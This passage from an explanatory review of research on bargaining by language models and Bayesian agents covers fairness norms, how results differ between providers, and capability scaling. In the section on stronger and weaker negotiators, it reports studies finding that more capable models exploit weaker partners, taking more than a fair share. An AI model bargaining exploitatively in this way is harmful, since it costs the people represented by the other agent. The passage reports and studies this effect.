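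Since the players couldn't see each other's values, exchanging equal numbers of chips was a standard of fairness that everyone could check, much like the equal splits that students chose in Jena. One player could still gain much more than the other from an equal exchange, because a chip may be worth ten times as much to one player as to another. In a survey after the game, people often gave fairness and cooperation as reasons for their decisions.

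The Bayesian agents' results show that an outcome can be efficient even when agents often reject offers. Each refusal used up one turn, but everyone learned something about the values of those who refused, so later offers could be better. However, these agents were playing against copies of themselves, which accepted any profitable trade. People who refuse offers they consider unfair might have rejected many more.

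Every group had only one kind of player, so the comparison resembles self-play more than cross-play. In the version published in 2026, Qian and colleagues report that language models usually accepted each other's cautious offers, while people refused each other's offers more often. We can't infer from either finding how a language model's generous offers would fare against a Bayesian agent, which would presumably accept them and offer little in return.

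### Knowing what the other side wants

Language models have improved since then. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios from a business school negotiation course, and GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had taken a semester of instruction.

Agents can get good results without good strategy. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language models bargained over several issues at once. They often worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but rarely used this to propose trades in which each side gave up what it valued less. Opening offers and small concessions from turn to turn had more influence on the result.

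The models in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also used their bargaining position poorly. Sellers with a weak fallback and little time still opened at extremely high prices, and buyers in a strong position opened extremely low. The models tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak, the reverse of what the Nash solution implies. Many deals fell at one end of the bargaining range. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, reached the seller's maximum of $235,000 in four of the six scenarios.

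Who gains also depends on which company made the model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining with private information in supply chains. The agents realised most of the available gains, but only after delays, and their division varied markedly between providers. When models from different providers negotiated, the choice of provider could matter as much as the choice between a stronger and a weaker model from the same provider. An agent's bargaining power also depended on its partner.

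Like the separately trained agents of 2021, models from different providers were developed without anyone coordinating their standards. But differences in how they divide a surplus could come from skill, patience or habit as easily as from a view of fairness, so these results are not direct evidence of normative disagreement. Complete failures like those in the concert game were also rare. Agents that can exchange offers over many rounds can discover that their claims conflict and concede, which the small agents could not do.

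### Stronger and weaker negotiators

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined what happens as language models become more capable. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided which shared projects to fund. They measured capability with a public rating based on people's comparisons of models' answers, and varied how much reasoning the models could do before replying.

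More capable agents raised the total surplus, but they also took more of it from weaker partners. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve a model's results.

An owner who switches to a stronger agent may therefore gain at the other side's expense even though the total grows. Suppose two weak agents each take 45 of the 100 hours of machine time, leaving 10 idle. If A's owner switches to a stronger agent that secures 60 hours and leaves B with 40, no time is wasted, but B has 5 fewer hours than before. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise concludes that greater general capability is not enough to make negotiations rational and fair.

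How much weaker agents lose depends on the game. Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining remained more stable than the other two games when agents differed in capability. A Princeton thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), found the clearest signs of exploitation in dividing items and negotiating diplomatic accords. In the budgeting game, agents mainly struggled to coordinate on projects when money was scarce. These findings are hard to reconcile if the treaties and the accords are the same game, so the ranking of the games is less certain than the general effect of capability.

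In the thesis, an agent exploits its partner when it gets more than a fair share, which in the first two games means its share under the Nash solution. The amount of exploitation therefore depends on the welfare function. In the concert game, an A that always gets Bach receives 4 instead of the 3 it would get under the Nash solution, so it exploits B by the Nash standard but not by the utilitarian one.
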